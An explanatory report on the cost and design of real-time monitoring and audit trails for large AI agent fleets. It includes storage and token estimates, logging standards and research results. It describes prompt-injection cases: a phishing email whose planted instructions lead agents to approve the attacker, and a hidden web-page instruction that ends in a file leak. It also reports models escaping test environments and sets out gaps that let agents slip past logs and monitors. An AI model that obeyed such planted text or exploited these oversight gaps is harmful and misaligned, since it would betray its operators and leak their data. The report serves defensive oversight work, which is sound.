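# The cost of monitoring large AI agent networks in real time and keeping complete audit trails

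## What monitoring and audit trails do in a network of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line, a mail account or a database. Some organisations now run thousands of agents at once, and the agents write code, make payments and hand each other work. Someone has to monitor the agents' actions while there is still time to stop them, and keep an audit trail that lets an outsider work out later what happened. Both take computing power, storage and people's attention, and the amount needed rises with the number of agents.

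The need for monitoring has grown because agents increasingly take actions rather than only look things up. According to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), the share of agents' tools that directly edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) cites the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI models at the AI platform Hugging Face as a reason to watch agents continuously. The paper simulates four agents that handle a company's security alerts. A triage agent sorts the alerts and passes cases to a threat-intelligence agent, a response agent and an assistant for the staff. An attacker sends a phishing email with instructions buried in its text, presented as coming from a "trusted relay".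 The triage agent reads the email and passes the request on. The threat-intelligence agent adds the sender to the list of approved senders, the system releases the quarantined mail, and the final report describes the campaign as resolved. The attack works without a break-in because each agent trusts what the previous one tells it.

A *step* in such a run is one model call plus the tool action and tool output that follow it. When the triage agent opens the email, the model receives the alert and requests the message, and the mail system returns the text. A *trajectory* is all the steps of one agent's run, so the phishing incident is spread over several trajectories, and no single one records the whole incident. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Providers charge by the token, so tokens are a convenient unit for measuring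 both how much an agent has done and the cost of having a second model read it.

The four agents form an *agent network*, a set of agents that exchange messages, delegate work or share tools, files or memory. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) count agents as interacting even when they only change an environment that others use, so an agent that edits a shared file in effect sends a message to every agent that later opens it. They also argue that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system, and that their coordination may look like ordinary traffic even to an observer who can see every message.

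### Deciding now, and proving it later

A *monitor* is a rule, a classifier or a model that reads agent activity and flags or blocks some of it. The proposal to run monitors over agents in real time got an early and careful statement from Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They would have the companies that run agents, and the companies whose tools the agents call, analyse activity as it happens and step in when something looks wrong. They expect software to do most of this, given the speed and number of the actions. Human habits point the same way: participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers who use coding agents, rarely watched them at work and mostly relied on reviewing the finished output. (They tended to give their agents small, quick tasks, which may explain part of it.)

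Real-time monitoring does not require keeping logs. Chan and colleagues compare it to the moderation filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately whether or not the app stores the chat. This matters to business customers with confidential data, and some cloud providers already offer them language models without logging, on condition that a real-time check for abuse stays on. "No logging" may not be literal, since Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. A monitor that looks for patterns also has to retain some information. To detect that an agent read sensitive data and then sent a file out of the company, it must retain the first step until the second occurs.

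Because a monitor works in real time, it can only find what is recognisable at that moment. Chan and colleagues therefore think monitoring best suits clear rules, such as bans on certain activities or on leaking sensitive information, limits on tools, and usage caps. They would add alarms for unusual behaviour and growing influence, such as a very large transaction or an agent that starts many sub-agents to work on parts of its task. The operator could then pause the agent until its user confirms the action, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. Some alarms would have to combine data from several agents, because a price rise that is normal for one agent may be collusion if twenty make it in step.

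An *audit trail* is a record from which a third party can establish who did what, when and on whose authority, and can check that the record is intact. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it similarly for the whole life of a model, from training to deployment, as a chronological, tamper-evident record that ties technical decisions to the people who owned and approved them. Tamper-evident means that an inspector can detect any later change or deletion. Unlike the output of real-time monitoring, the record may go unread for months, so missing entries do more harm than slow searches.

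*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an audit trail can be incomplete. In its example, a company agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email for an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. An auditor must then establish what happened and in what context, whether it broke policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. Suppose the log records only the database query and the sent email. It omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded second attempt. The auditor cannot tell from this log whether the agent followed the policy throughout or found a way around it.

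Delegation makes this worse. In another of their examples, Agent A hands a task to Agent B, B uses a third-party add-on, and the add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but not A's request, so an auditor can see who carried out the action but cannot find out who initiated it. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds. For example, the rule "this tool needs prior user approval" cannot be checked in a system that never records approvals.

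### What each job misses

When the phishing simulation runs with monitoring, a simple rule flags the edit to the approved-sender list before it takes effect, and a second model traces the edit to instructions planted in the email. The system then blocks the edit and isolates the threat-intelligence agent, and no mail leaves quarantine. Without monitoring, a perfect audit trail would record every step of the attack but would not stop it, because the mail would be out before anyone read the trail. Real incidents can also do harm before anyone notices. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

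Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent that screens CVs, holds interviews, makes the final decisions and later analyses how the new staff perform. If the agent is biased against some group of applicants, each rejection may still comply with the rules, so a monitor that judges one action at a time would have nothing to flag. The bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions, possibly from several companies and possibly after the agent has been retired. A company that filtered actions in real time but stored no records could not make that comparison.

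Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used both real-time monitoring and stored records within a month in the summer of 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that looks for a model trying to break out of its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations, which was possible only because the transcripts had been kept. The monitors found some faulty environment settings that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

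That search also shows that a monitor need not work in real time. A *synchronous check* must finish before the action may run. An *asynchronous check* happens during or after the action, so it can raise an alert but cannot prevent that action. Developers often call asynchronous checks offline monitoring. They overlap with both monitoring and audit trails because they look for trouble in material that someone has chosen to keep.

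### The quantities that pull against each other

*Coverage* is the share of agent activity that a monitor reads or a record contains. Operators can overestimate it because they leave agents they don't know about out of the total. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that there were no methods for telling when an agent had created a sub-agent. A record with high coverage can also still lack important detail. If a log notes every database call but omits the queries and the returned data, it covers every call, but nobody can reconstruct any of them from it.

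*Cost* includes computing, storage and staff time. According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which is already expensive. The cost depends heavily on how the monitoring is designed. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations in model outputs, whose computing overhead fell from 23% to about 1% once a light check screened all the traffic and only the small share that looked risky got more intensive analysis.

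*Latency* is the delay a check adds, or the time that passes before an alert. In timings from *The Agent Knew* (2026), one call to a monitor model with 27 billion parameters took 33 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The agents' turns took 5.8, 8.8 and 30 seconds, depending on the model. If the fastest agent had to wait for the monitor's result on every turn, it would run at less than a sixth of its normal speed. Handling 24 monitor calls together cut the computing time to 3.17 GPU-seconds a call, about a tenth. But the whole batch still needs 76 GPU-seconds, so on a single GPU it would take more than twice as long to finish as a lone call.

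The last two measures describe the verdicts. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. They tend to rise together because a monitor that flags cases on weaker evidence usually flags more of both kinds. Zhang and colleagues flag a run when their auditing model returns one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious". If they required only one "suspicious" verdict, they would flag at least as many harmful runs and at least as many harmless ones from the same set of verdicts.

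Their main experiment measured most of these quantities together. They replayed 81 harmful and 68 harmless agent runs, recorded on a public set of workplace tasks, and compared an auditing model that checked every action with one that checked only the actions flagged by inexpensive rules. They tested the first version of the rules, then tested again after another model had used separate runs to tune the rules and the auditor's instructions.

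| What the auditing model checked | Recall | False positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions picked by untuned rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions picked by tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

With the tuned rules, the auditor read 29% of the actions and used 31% of the tokens, and recall fell by almost nine percentage points. It missed ten harmful runs that full auditing had caught. In five of them, the rules had skipped the action that revealed the harm; two of these actions were browser clicks that the recording identified only by number. In the other five, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too leniently, so more coverage alone would not have fixed those misses.

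The tuned version also raised fewer false alarms, so a gain on one measure does not always mean a loss on another. The untuned rules show that a bad selection can save tokens and still do worse on both kinds of error. The improvement in false alarms is uncertain, though. The drop from 11.8% to 5.9% was a change from eight to four of 68 harmless runs, and on a different held-back set the tuned version wrongly flagged 24.2% of harmless runs. Even a 5.9% rate would be a burden where nearly all runs are harmless. If one run in a thousand were harmful, to take an assumed rate, the monitor would raise about 59 false alarms for at most one real one.

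### Can anyone do this at scale?

Srikumar and Nguyen say that monitoring infrastructure "doesn't exist yet in any mature form" for the number and complexity of agents that companies are deploying. A bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and message of its client-onboarding agents would find the data impractical to keep and process, and other firms would hold some of it without sharing it. Real-time detection adds computing costs, and people with the right expertise still have to judge each flag. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to base the level of monitoring on the stakes, watching high-stakes agents closely and the rest lightly, rather than on engineering budgets.

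Some developers report much closer to complete coverage of their own agents. Anthropic says it has extended offline monitoring beyond high-risk tests and training to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, though it gives no percentage. OpenAI also uses monitor models to review what its internal agents have done. By these accounts, wide coverage is already routine, at least for a company that runs both the agents and the monitors and can accept some verdicts after the agents have acted.

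Outsiders have little information for comparing the two positions. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, finds that what Anthropic and OpenAI publish does not let anyone else assess how well their offline monitoring works overall. It recommends that companies report, among other things, what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment and how long they take to detect an attack.

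## Estimating how much activity there is to watch

The cost of monitoring a fleet of agents depends first on how much the agents do. Companies publish little about this, so the calculations from here on use a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents that run continuously. Each agent takes one step a minute, each step adds 2,000 new tokens (what the model writes plus what the tool returns), and a trajectory lasts 100 steps. These figures are all assumptions, as is the size of four bytes per token, which is roughly right for English text.

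A day has 1,440 minutes, so the fleet takes 1.44 million steps a day, in 14,400 trajectories of 100 minutes each. The steps add 2.88 billion new tokens, or about 11.5 GB of text. That would fit on a cheap memory stick, but it is far too much for people to read. If the text were ordinary English and each person read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, keeping up would take 18,000 readers, or 18 for each agent.

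### Why the same activity can look 50 times larger

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so each time it continues a task, the agent's software has to send it the original task, everything it has written so far and every tool result. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied eight models on 500 real software problems. The models worked through OpenHands, a program that lets a model read, edit and run code. OpenHands carried the full history unchanged into each round.

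Suppose each step adds *d* new tokens and a trajectory has *n* steps. The first call puts *d* tokens through the model, the second 2*d*, and the last *nd*. The total is

*d* + 2*d* + 3*d* + … + *nd* = *n*(*n* + 1)*d*/2

because the first and last terms add up to (*n* + 1)*d*, the second and second-last do too, and there are *n*/2 such pairs. With 100 steps of 2,000 tokens, the total is 10.1 million tokens, while the trajectory contains only 200,000 tokens of new text. The ratio between the two is (*n* + 1)/2, or 50.5, whatever the size of a step. Over a day, the example fleet puts about 145 billion tokens through its models. If the operator logs every request word for word, the log grows by about 582 GB a day instead of 11.5 GB.

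The formula counts each tool result from the step that produces it, but the model first reads the result in the next call. Correcting for this lowers the total by at most 2%. The formula also omits fixed instructions and tool descriptions. If they came to 5,000 tokens, resending them 100 times would add 500,000 tokens, or 5%.

The ratio of tokens processed to new tokens rises with the length of a run. A run of 200 steps puts 40.2 million tokens through the model for 400,000 new ones. An operator who lets the same agents run twice as long before starting afresh doubles the daily size of a word-for-word log, though the agents do no more work in a day. When steps are similar in size, input tokens grow quadratically with the number of steps, not exponentially as Bai and colleagues say. Some agent software shortens or summarises old context once it gets too long. This caps the size of each call,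 and from then on the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

The right figure, 11.5 GB or 582 GB, depends on the design. Nearly all of the difference is repeated text, so deduplication, which stores each piece of text once, can remove most of it. A monitor that reads each new step once reads 2.88 billion tokens a day. Rereading the whole trajectory after every step raises that to 145 billion, all of which the operator pays for.

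The factor of 50 also assumes that one agent does the whole job. If five sub-agents each took 20 of the 100 steps, and each started with an empty context, the new text would still be 200,000 tokens but the total would fall to 2.1 million. The factor can be even lower in practice. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an analysis of ChatDev, a group of agents that develop software together, in which input made up 53.9% of all tokens. The models generated the rest, which is new text by definition, so the total was at most about 2.2 times the new text. In the same analysis, the code-review phase used 59.4% of the tokens, so checking may make up most of the activity to watch in a network where agents check each other's work.

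### What grows with the number of agents

If each agent keeps the same pace, steps and text grow in proportion to the number of agents, but the number of possible relationships between agents grows roughly with the square of that number. Each of *N* agents could deal with *N* − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs. The table applies the example fleet's assumptions to three sizes of network, with the added assumption that each agent deals with eight others.

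| Quantity | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps a day | 144,000 | 1.44 million | 43.2 million |
| New text a day | 1.15 GB | 11.5 GB | 346 GB |
| Word-for-word log of requests, a day | 58 GB | 582 GB | 17.5 TB |
| Pairs in contact | 400 | 4,000 | 120,000 |
| Possible pairs | 4,950 | 499,500 | 450 million |

Going from 1,000 agents to 30,000 multiplies every row by 30 except the last, the number of possible pairs, which increases about 900 times. A monitor that compared every agent with every other would have to check all of those pairs, so detection over pairs and groups needs some way to select which ones to check.

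The number of messages depends on how many links agents actually use. If each agent in the example fleet sent one message an hour to each of its eight partners, the network would carry 8,000 messages an hour. If each agent sent one to every other agent, it would carry 999,000. A shared message board falls between the two. The system stores a post once, but 999 other agents may read it. The post then stays in each reader's context, and the model processes it again at every later step. A 500-token post that everyone reads adds about half a million tokens of context across the fleet, before counting the repeated processing.

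### A formula for the size of the record

Algithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, gives a formula for how large a record of such a network becomes. (MAS stands for multi-agent systems.) The agents in question are small learning programs that share a resource or pay into a common pot, rather than language models. The proposed system logs what each agent does, and runs a statistical test to judge which earlier events influenced it. Algithami's bound on the storage is

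O(*T*(*N* + *dh*))

Here *T* is the number of rounds, in each of which every agent acts once, and *N* is the number of agents. *d* now means the largest number of agents that any one agent can message, rather than tokens. The causal horizon *h* is how many rounds back the system looks for influences. O(…) means that storage grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets, ignoring the bytes per entry. Each of the *T* rounds therefore adds *N* event records and up to *dh* links from events to their likely causes.

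The bound depends on *d* staying small as the network grows. If each agent has at most eight partners, a network with ten times as many agents needs at most ten times the storage. If every agent could write to every other, *d* would be *N* − 1 and would grow with the network.

Algithami works through a case with 100 agents, *d* = 8, *h* = 8, a million rounds and 40 bytes an entry. Each round has 100 + 64 = 164 entries, so a million rounds come to 6.56 GB. The paper gives about 492 MB for the same formula and inputs, which is about 13 times too small. Using 3 bytes an entry would give exactly 492 MB, so the paper may have used the wrong constant, but this is a guess.

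Other figures in the paper don't agree either. An appendix allows 40 bytes for a record and 32 for a link, which makes 4,000 + 2,048 = 6,048 bytes a round, or about 6 GB in all. But the appendix gives the result as 79 KB a round, which would mean 79 GB. The paper also uses *dh* inconsistently. The full proof allows *dh* links a round for the whole network, while the shorter version allows *dh* links for each record. On the second reading, 100 records could bring 6,400 links a round, and the total would be about 209 GB.

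The main claim still holds after the most natural correction: storage still grows linearly with the number of rounds, and 6.6 GB fits in the 16 GB of memory that Algithami expects the servers to have. The 492 MB figure was not measured. The main experiments ran for 2,000 rounds, not a million, and used a plain event log without the cryptographic signing and distributed storage of the full design. In simulations of up to 500 agents, communication grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. For 10,000 agents or more, Algithami expects to need further compression.

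The larger problem for anyone budgeting an audit trail is that the 40-byte records don't include what the agents read or wrote. Each record holds the time, the agent's identity, a reward score and two hashes, one of what the agent observed and one of what it did. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from some content, and its length is the same however long the content is. At 40 bytes a step, the example fleet would fill only 58 MB a day, 200 times less than its new text, but nobody can recover an email from its hash. An auditor who also has a saved copy can use the hash to confirm that the copy is unchanged, but the formula leaves out the storage needed for that copy. Algithami advises deleting the raw local data, for privacy, once the hashes are in the ledger. If that were done in the phishing case from the previous section, the auditor could prove that the triage agent read something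 but couldn't find out that it contained instructions.

### How the example compares with real fleets

A thousand agents is a modest number for the largest AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) measures how well the company oversees its own agents. Its main figures, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, are that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number of agents at over 30,000.

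These two figures allow a rough check on the assumed pace of one step a minute. Thirty thousand agents running nonstop through the 31 days of August would log 1.34 billion agent-minutes, so a billion decisions is about 0.75 a minute for each agent. That is close to the assumed pace if both figures cover the same agents and a "decision" is roughly a step. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* attributes the decisions to research and engineering agents, which makes the first condition plausible.

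Anthropic's offline monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, according to Mint, and Business Today puts that at one or two in every 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A billion decisions in August is about 226 million a week, so the average transcript would hold only two to five decisions. Either a "transcript" is much shorter than a 100-step trajectory, or the offline system covers far more activity than the billion decisions. Treating each transcript as a 100-step trajectory would overestimate the load many times over.

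Much smaller groups of agents also do serious work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel for over 800 hours in total, shared their findings on a forum, and used roughly $18,000 of computing. At one step a minute, 800 hours would be 48,000 steps, which the example fleet takes in 48 minutes.

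The measurements by Bai and colleagues are the best comparison for tokens per run, though they cover only software repair and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, so their averages must be above 1.5 million. A run in which each step adds 2,000 tokens passes 1.5 million total tokens at its 39th step. Averaged over all models and runs, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. The example's 10.1 million tokens per trajectory therefore describes a long run on a hard task, and an operator whose agents mostly do short jobs can expect a much smaller total.

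### Measuring one's own load

An operator with agents already running can replace the assumptions with measurements. *FlowPlan* (2026), which tests a way to make coding agents use fewer tokens, counts tokens sensibly by adding up four figures that the model provider reports for each call: uncached input, cache writes, cache reads and output. A cache holds text that the provider has already processed, so that the model need not process it again. The sum includes auxiliary calls that an operator would miss by counting only the main loop, such as those from a separate stage in which the model reflects on its work.

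Cache reads usually make up most of the total, and they are mainly resent context. Adding up the other three figures usually overstates the amount of new text, because what the model writes in one call normally comes back as input in the next and is counted twice. Old text also counts as fresh input again when a cache expires. It is safer to measure new text from the content itself, counting each message and tool result once, and to use the provider's figures for the total.

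A few trial runs will not give a reliable average. Bai and colleagues ran every problem four times with each model, and the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. At the extreme, the difference was 30-fold. Asking people or models for an estimate beforehand is of limited help. Human experts' ratings of difficulty matched token use only loosely, and 6.7% of the tasks they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour. The models' own forecasts correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best and were consistently too low. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports more success with a cheap probe that predicts the token cost of a new task, so a small test seems more reliable than either kind of estimate.

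Activity can also come in bursts well above the average rate. The example fleet takes about 17 steps a second if the work is spread evenly over 24 hours. If the agents did the same work in an eight-hour day, the rate would be 50 a second, and if all 1,000 agents restarted together after an outage, 1,000 steps could arrive almost at once. A monitor built for the average would fall behind and delay any agent waiting for a synchronous check. Bursts can also cause records to be lost. Algithami's system limits the traffic on each link, sends at most two records a round and drops the less important ones beyond that. Local buffers keep recent events for a while, but the central log would have gaps in the busy periods that an investigator might care about.

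Retries use more tokens than they appear to. If failed attempts add ten steps to a 100-step trajectory, the new text grows by 10% but the total text the model processes grows by 21%, because the extra steps come at the end, when the context is longest. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews research that found failed attempts used more tokens than successful ones. The extra tokens went to retry loops, repeated views of the same files and further output after the agent already had a working solution. An estimate based only on successful runs will therefore be too low, though the size of the effect depends on the model. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, while Bai and colleagues found a difference of less than half a million for GPT-5.

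Sub-agents can make the count even less accurate. If each of the 1,000 agents starts four helpers that work at the same pace, the fleet has 5,000 agents, five times the steps and about 25 times the possible pairs. A list of the agents that people launched would leave out the helpers. The provider's bill is a useful cross-check because it includes every call made through the company's account, whichever agent made it.

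Attempts to reduce the load can backfire. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and reread it. In another experiment it cites, the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between agent programs running the same model. An operator who changes the agents' software should therefore measure the load again, even if the model stays the same.

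## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

The average model call in the example fleet contains about 404 KB of text, nearly all of it repeated from earlier calls. Algithami's design logs 40 bytes per step. An operator has to choose an amount between the two, and that choice determines which questions an auditor can answer months later.

### Four levels of record

The smallest useful record is *event metadata*: the time, the agent, the model, the tool, the number of tokens and whether the call succeeded. This takes an assumed 300 bytes a step. The next level adds hashes of the input, the output and the previous record, which take about 200 more bytes when written as text. The total of about 500 bytes is close to the average of 524 bytes that Shah and Kathrotia (2026) measured for records of this type in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

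A record with full content adds the step's 8 KB of new text, provided the system stores each piece once and notes which pieces went into each prompt. To replay a step, an investigator also needs the model version and settings, the tool definitions, the agent's memory, and the files and databases as they stood at the time. Tool definitions rarely change, so one stored copy can serve many steps. Changed files take more room. The table assumes 0.5 KB of settings a step, plus 200 KB of changed files in one step out of ten, or 20 KB on average. (Most steps change nothing that a recovery would need, according to research on checkpoints that Shah and Kathrotia cite.)

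The audit questions come from the phishing case, in which one agent read a malicious email and another added its sender to the approved list.

| Level of record | Per step | Fleet, per day | Can answer | Cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.3 KB | 0.43 GB | Which agent edited the list, and when? | Is this saved email the one the agent read? |
| Metadata and hashes | 0.5 KB | 0.72 GB | Is this saved email the one the agent read? | What did the email say, if nobody saved it? |
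| Full inputs and outputs | 8.5 KB | 12 GB | What did the email say, and what did each agent do next? | Would the agent have edited the list without the email? |
| Everything needed for replay | 29 KB | 42 GB | How often does the agent edit the list with the email, and without it? | What exactly happened inside the model the first time? |

Hashes can also show that two agents handled the same text, but only if the copies are identical. If the triage agent summarises the email before passing it on, the hashes will not match.

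Even with a complete record, an investigator may not be able to reproduce a step exactly. Reusing the random seed only makes the same answer more likely, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for recording what AI agents do. An investigator would therefore rerun the step several times under each condition and compare the results. This may not be possible if the provider has retired the model by the time of the audit.

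Auditing agents that work through a screen takes far more storage. A changing web page can't be fetched again later as the agent saw it, so the original screenshots have to be kept for an audit. Assuming 500 KB per screenshot, saving one at each step would add 720 GB a day for the example fleet, 17 times the size of the whole replayable record.

### Fields that join records together

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a group of agents that check customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The company logged the agents' tool calls, but an internal audit found that nobody could trace them to the customers' cases. A case number on every record would have fixed this. The agents were also retrieving an outdated policy and asking some customers for checks that were no longer required. Metadata alone would hide this problem, so an auditor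 also needs the version of each policy document that the agents retrieved.

Every record also needs the agent's identity and version, the task, and the parent task that started it. When one agent hands work to another, both should log the same delegation identifier so that an auditor can trace the work from one to the other. Guda and colleagues used one agent to fetch documents, another to draw conclusions and a third to combine the results, so they recorded the messages between agents as their main evidence rather than the individual model calls.

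Authority means the person or rule that permitted an action. The record should include the approval's identifier and scope. It should also show how many times agents have used the approval, because an agent that retries or resumes after a crash might make one approved payment twice.

The *harness*, the code that runs between model calls, should record the time and source of each event, because a model can misreport what it read or did. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent runs through a rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the checker flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. A single planted line of text also caused a naive check of where content came from to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia,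 2026) proposes recording events in a shared layer that carries the agents' interactions, so that the operator also doesn't have to trust each agent to log itself.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for telemetry, the data that software emits about how it is running. Its basic unit is a *span*, a timed record of one operation that can point to the operation that started it. Its conventions for generative AI give the fields common names, so tools from different companies can read each other's records.

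These conventions are unfinished. They have moved to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*), and Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that in August 2026 the repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release. Under the version on the main OpenTelemetry website, which predates the move, software built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format unless the operator opts in to the new one. Two agents in one fleet may therefore use different names for the same thing. An operator who keeps records for years should store the version of the conventions with those records.

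The website version has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the requested model and the one that answered, token counts, and an identifier for each tool call. Many are only recommended, or required only when available. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to capture instructions, messages or outputs unless the user asks for them, because the text is large and often sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that one line of Python is enough to start recording metadata about calls to an OpenAI model, but capturing the prompts and answers takes a separate setting.

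When volume or privacy is a concern in production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry plans to define a common way to write that reference but hasn't yet, so each operator has to create its own.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions have no field for who authorised an agent's run or under what limits. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* argues that the conventions suit a developer who wants to know which software ran, but that an auditor also needs the authorisation details. An operator can add fields for these, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

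### What *Auditable Agents* requires

Nian and colleagues turn the auditor's needs into six measurements. The first two are the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of required fields that each entry contains. The others are how many phases of a run the record covers, how many rules an auditor can conclusively check with it, how many actions have a complete chain of responsibility, and how well the record resists tampering. A run is auditable only if it reaches a minimum on all six. The operator sets the minimums, and the paper gives no guidance on what they should be.

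A missing log entry is ambiguous. If a log contains no approval for an action, either nobody approved it or the system failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but they consider the problem unsolved.

Measurements of Aegis suggest that recording agents' actions adds little delay. Aegis is a tool that intercepts each call before it runs, checks it and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds extra. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded the immediate executor of an action but only part of the chain of delegation that led to it.

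The evidence that most agents lack good records is weaker. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, but these are flaws in the code, such as tools that accept unchecked input from the model, and are only indirect evidence about logging. Nian and colleagues also tested a way to identify which agent wrote a text after the logs are gone, by having each agent leave a faint statistical signal in its choice of words. The method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly in groups of four to six agents. After they removed all the agents' identifiers, it scored 21–24% on attributing text to agents, against at most about 4% for the alternatives, which is still far too unreliable to replace a log. The same research group built all three tools, and nobody has yet run a complete audit with them on one real system.

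### What a tool-call log misses

Some failures happen between tool calls, while the harness is managing the agent's context and memory. Shah and Kathrotia propose a record at each of eight *state transfers*: observing a tool's output, assembling the prompt, compacting a long context into a summary, saving notes to long-term memory, merging those notes, acting, rolling back a failed attempt, and delegating.

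Studies they cite suggest that these transfers fail often. In one set of tests, compaction preserved an average of only 17% of the limits users had set. In another, merging memories removed the restrictions attached to a source in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, so an unverified claim could later pass for an authorised one. When the server kept cached working state from an attempt that had been rolled back, that state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The abandoned text was no longer in the request, so even a log of every prompt would not have shown the cause.

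Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The page is so long that the harness compacts the context and drops the user's rule against sending files outside the company. The agent saves part of the page to memory. A week later, another session loads that memory and sends a file out. A tool-call log records the page visit and the sending of the file but nothing that connects them. With transfer records, an auditor can trace the memory back to the page and see which compaction dropped the rule.

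Shah and Kathrotia tested the idea by building a harness that writes these records and running it 240 times. Half the runs were harmless, and the other half contained deliberate faults, with 20 runs for each of six fault types. The last column gives the share of faulty runs in which the record led back to the exact step that caused the fault.

| Record | Recall | False positive rate | Cause found |
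|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, simple checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry record raised false alarms because it contained no approvals, so permitted actions looked unauthorised. The links between pieces of content mattered most. Without them, transfer records led to the cause in only 48.3% of the faulty runs. However, Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults themselves, and the faults closely match the fields they had added, so a score of 98.3% would be surprising outside a test of this kind. The test is good evidence that an auditor needs these fields to find such faults, but it doesn't measure how common the faults are in real deployments.

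The simple records take little time to write and little space to store. The median time to write one ranged from 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the transfer. If each step in the example fleet assembles a prompt, takes an action and observes the result, the three records take up 1,631 bytes per step, or 2.35 GB a day across the fleet. Checking whether a summary has preserved a user's rule in different words takes an extra model call, and its cost on real workloads is unknown. OpenTelemetry spans can carry these records, so an operator doesn't need to replace an existing system. Shah and Kathrotia suggest starting with actions and approvals, then adding the sources of content, then compaction and memory, and finally rollback.

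### The legal minimum

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties on high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for screening job applicants or assessing consumers' creditworthiness. A fleet of coding agents would usually fall outside that category. Guda and colleagues quote Article 12 as requiring high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring its operation, and following its performance once it is on the market.

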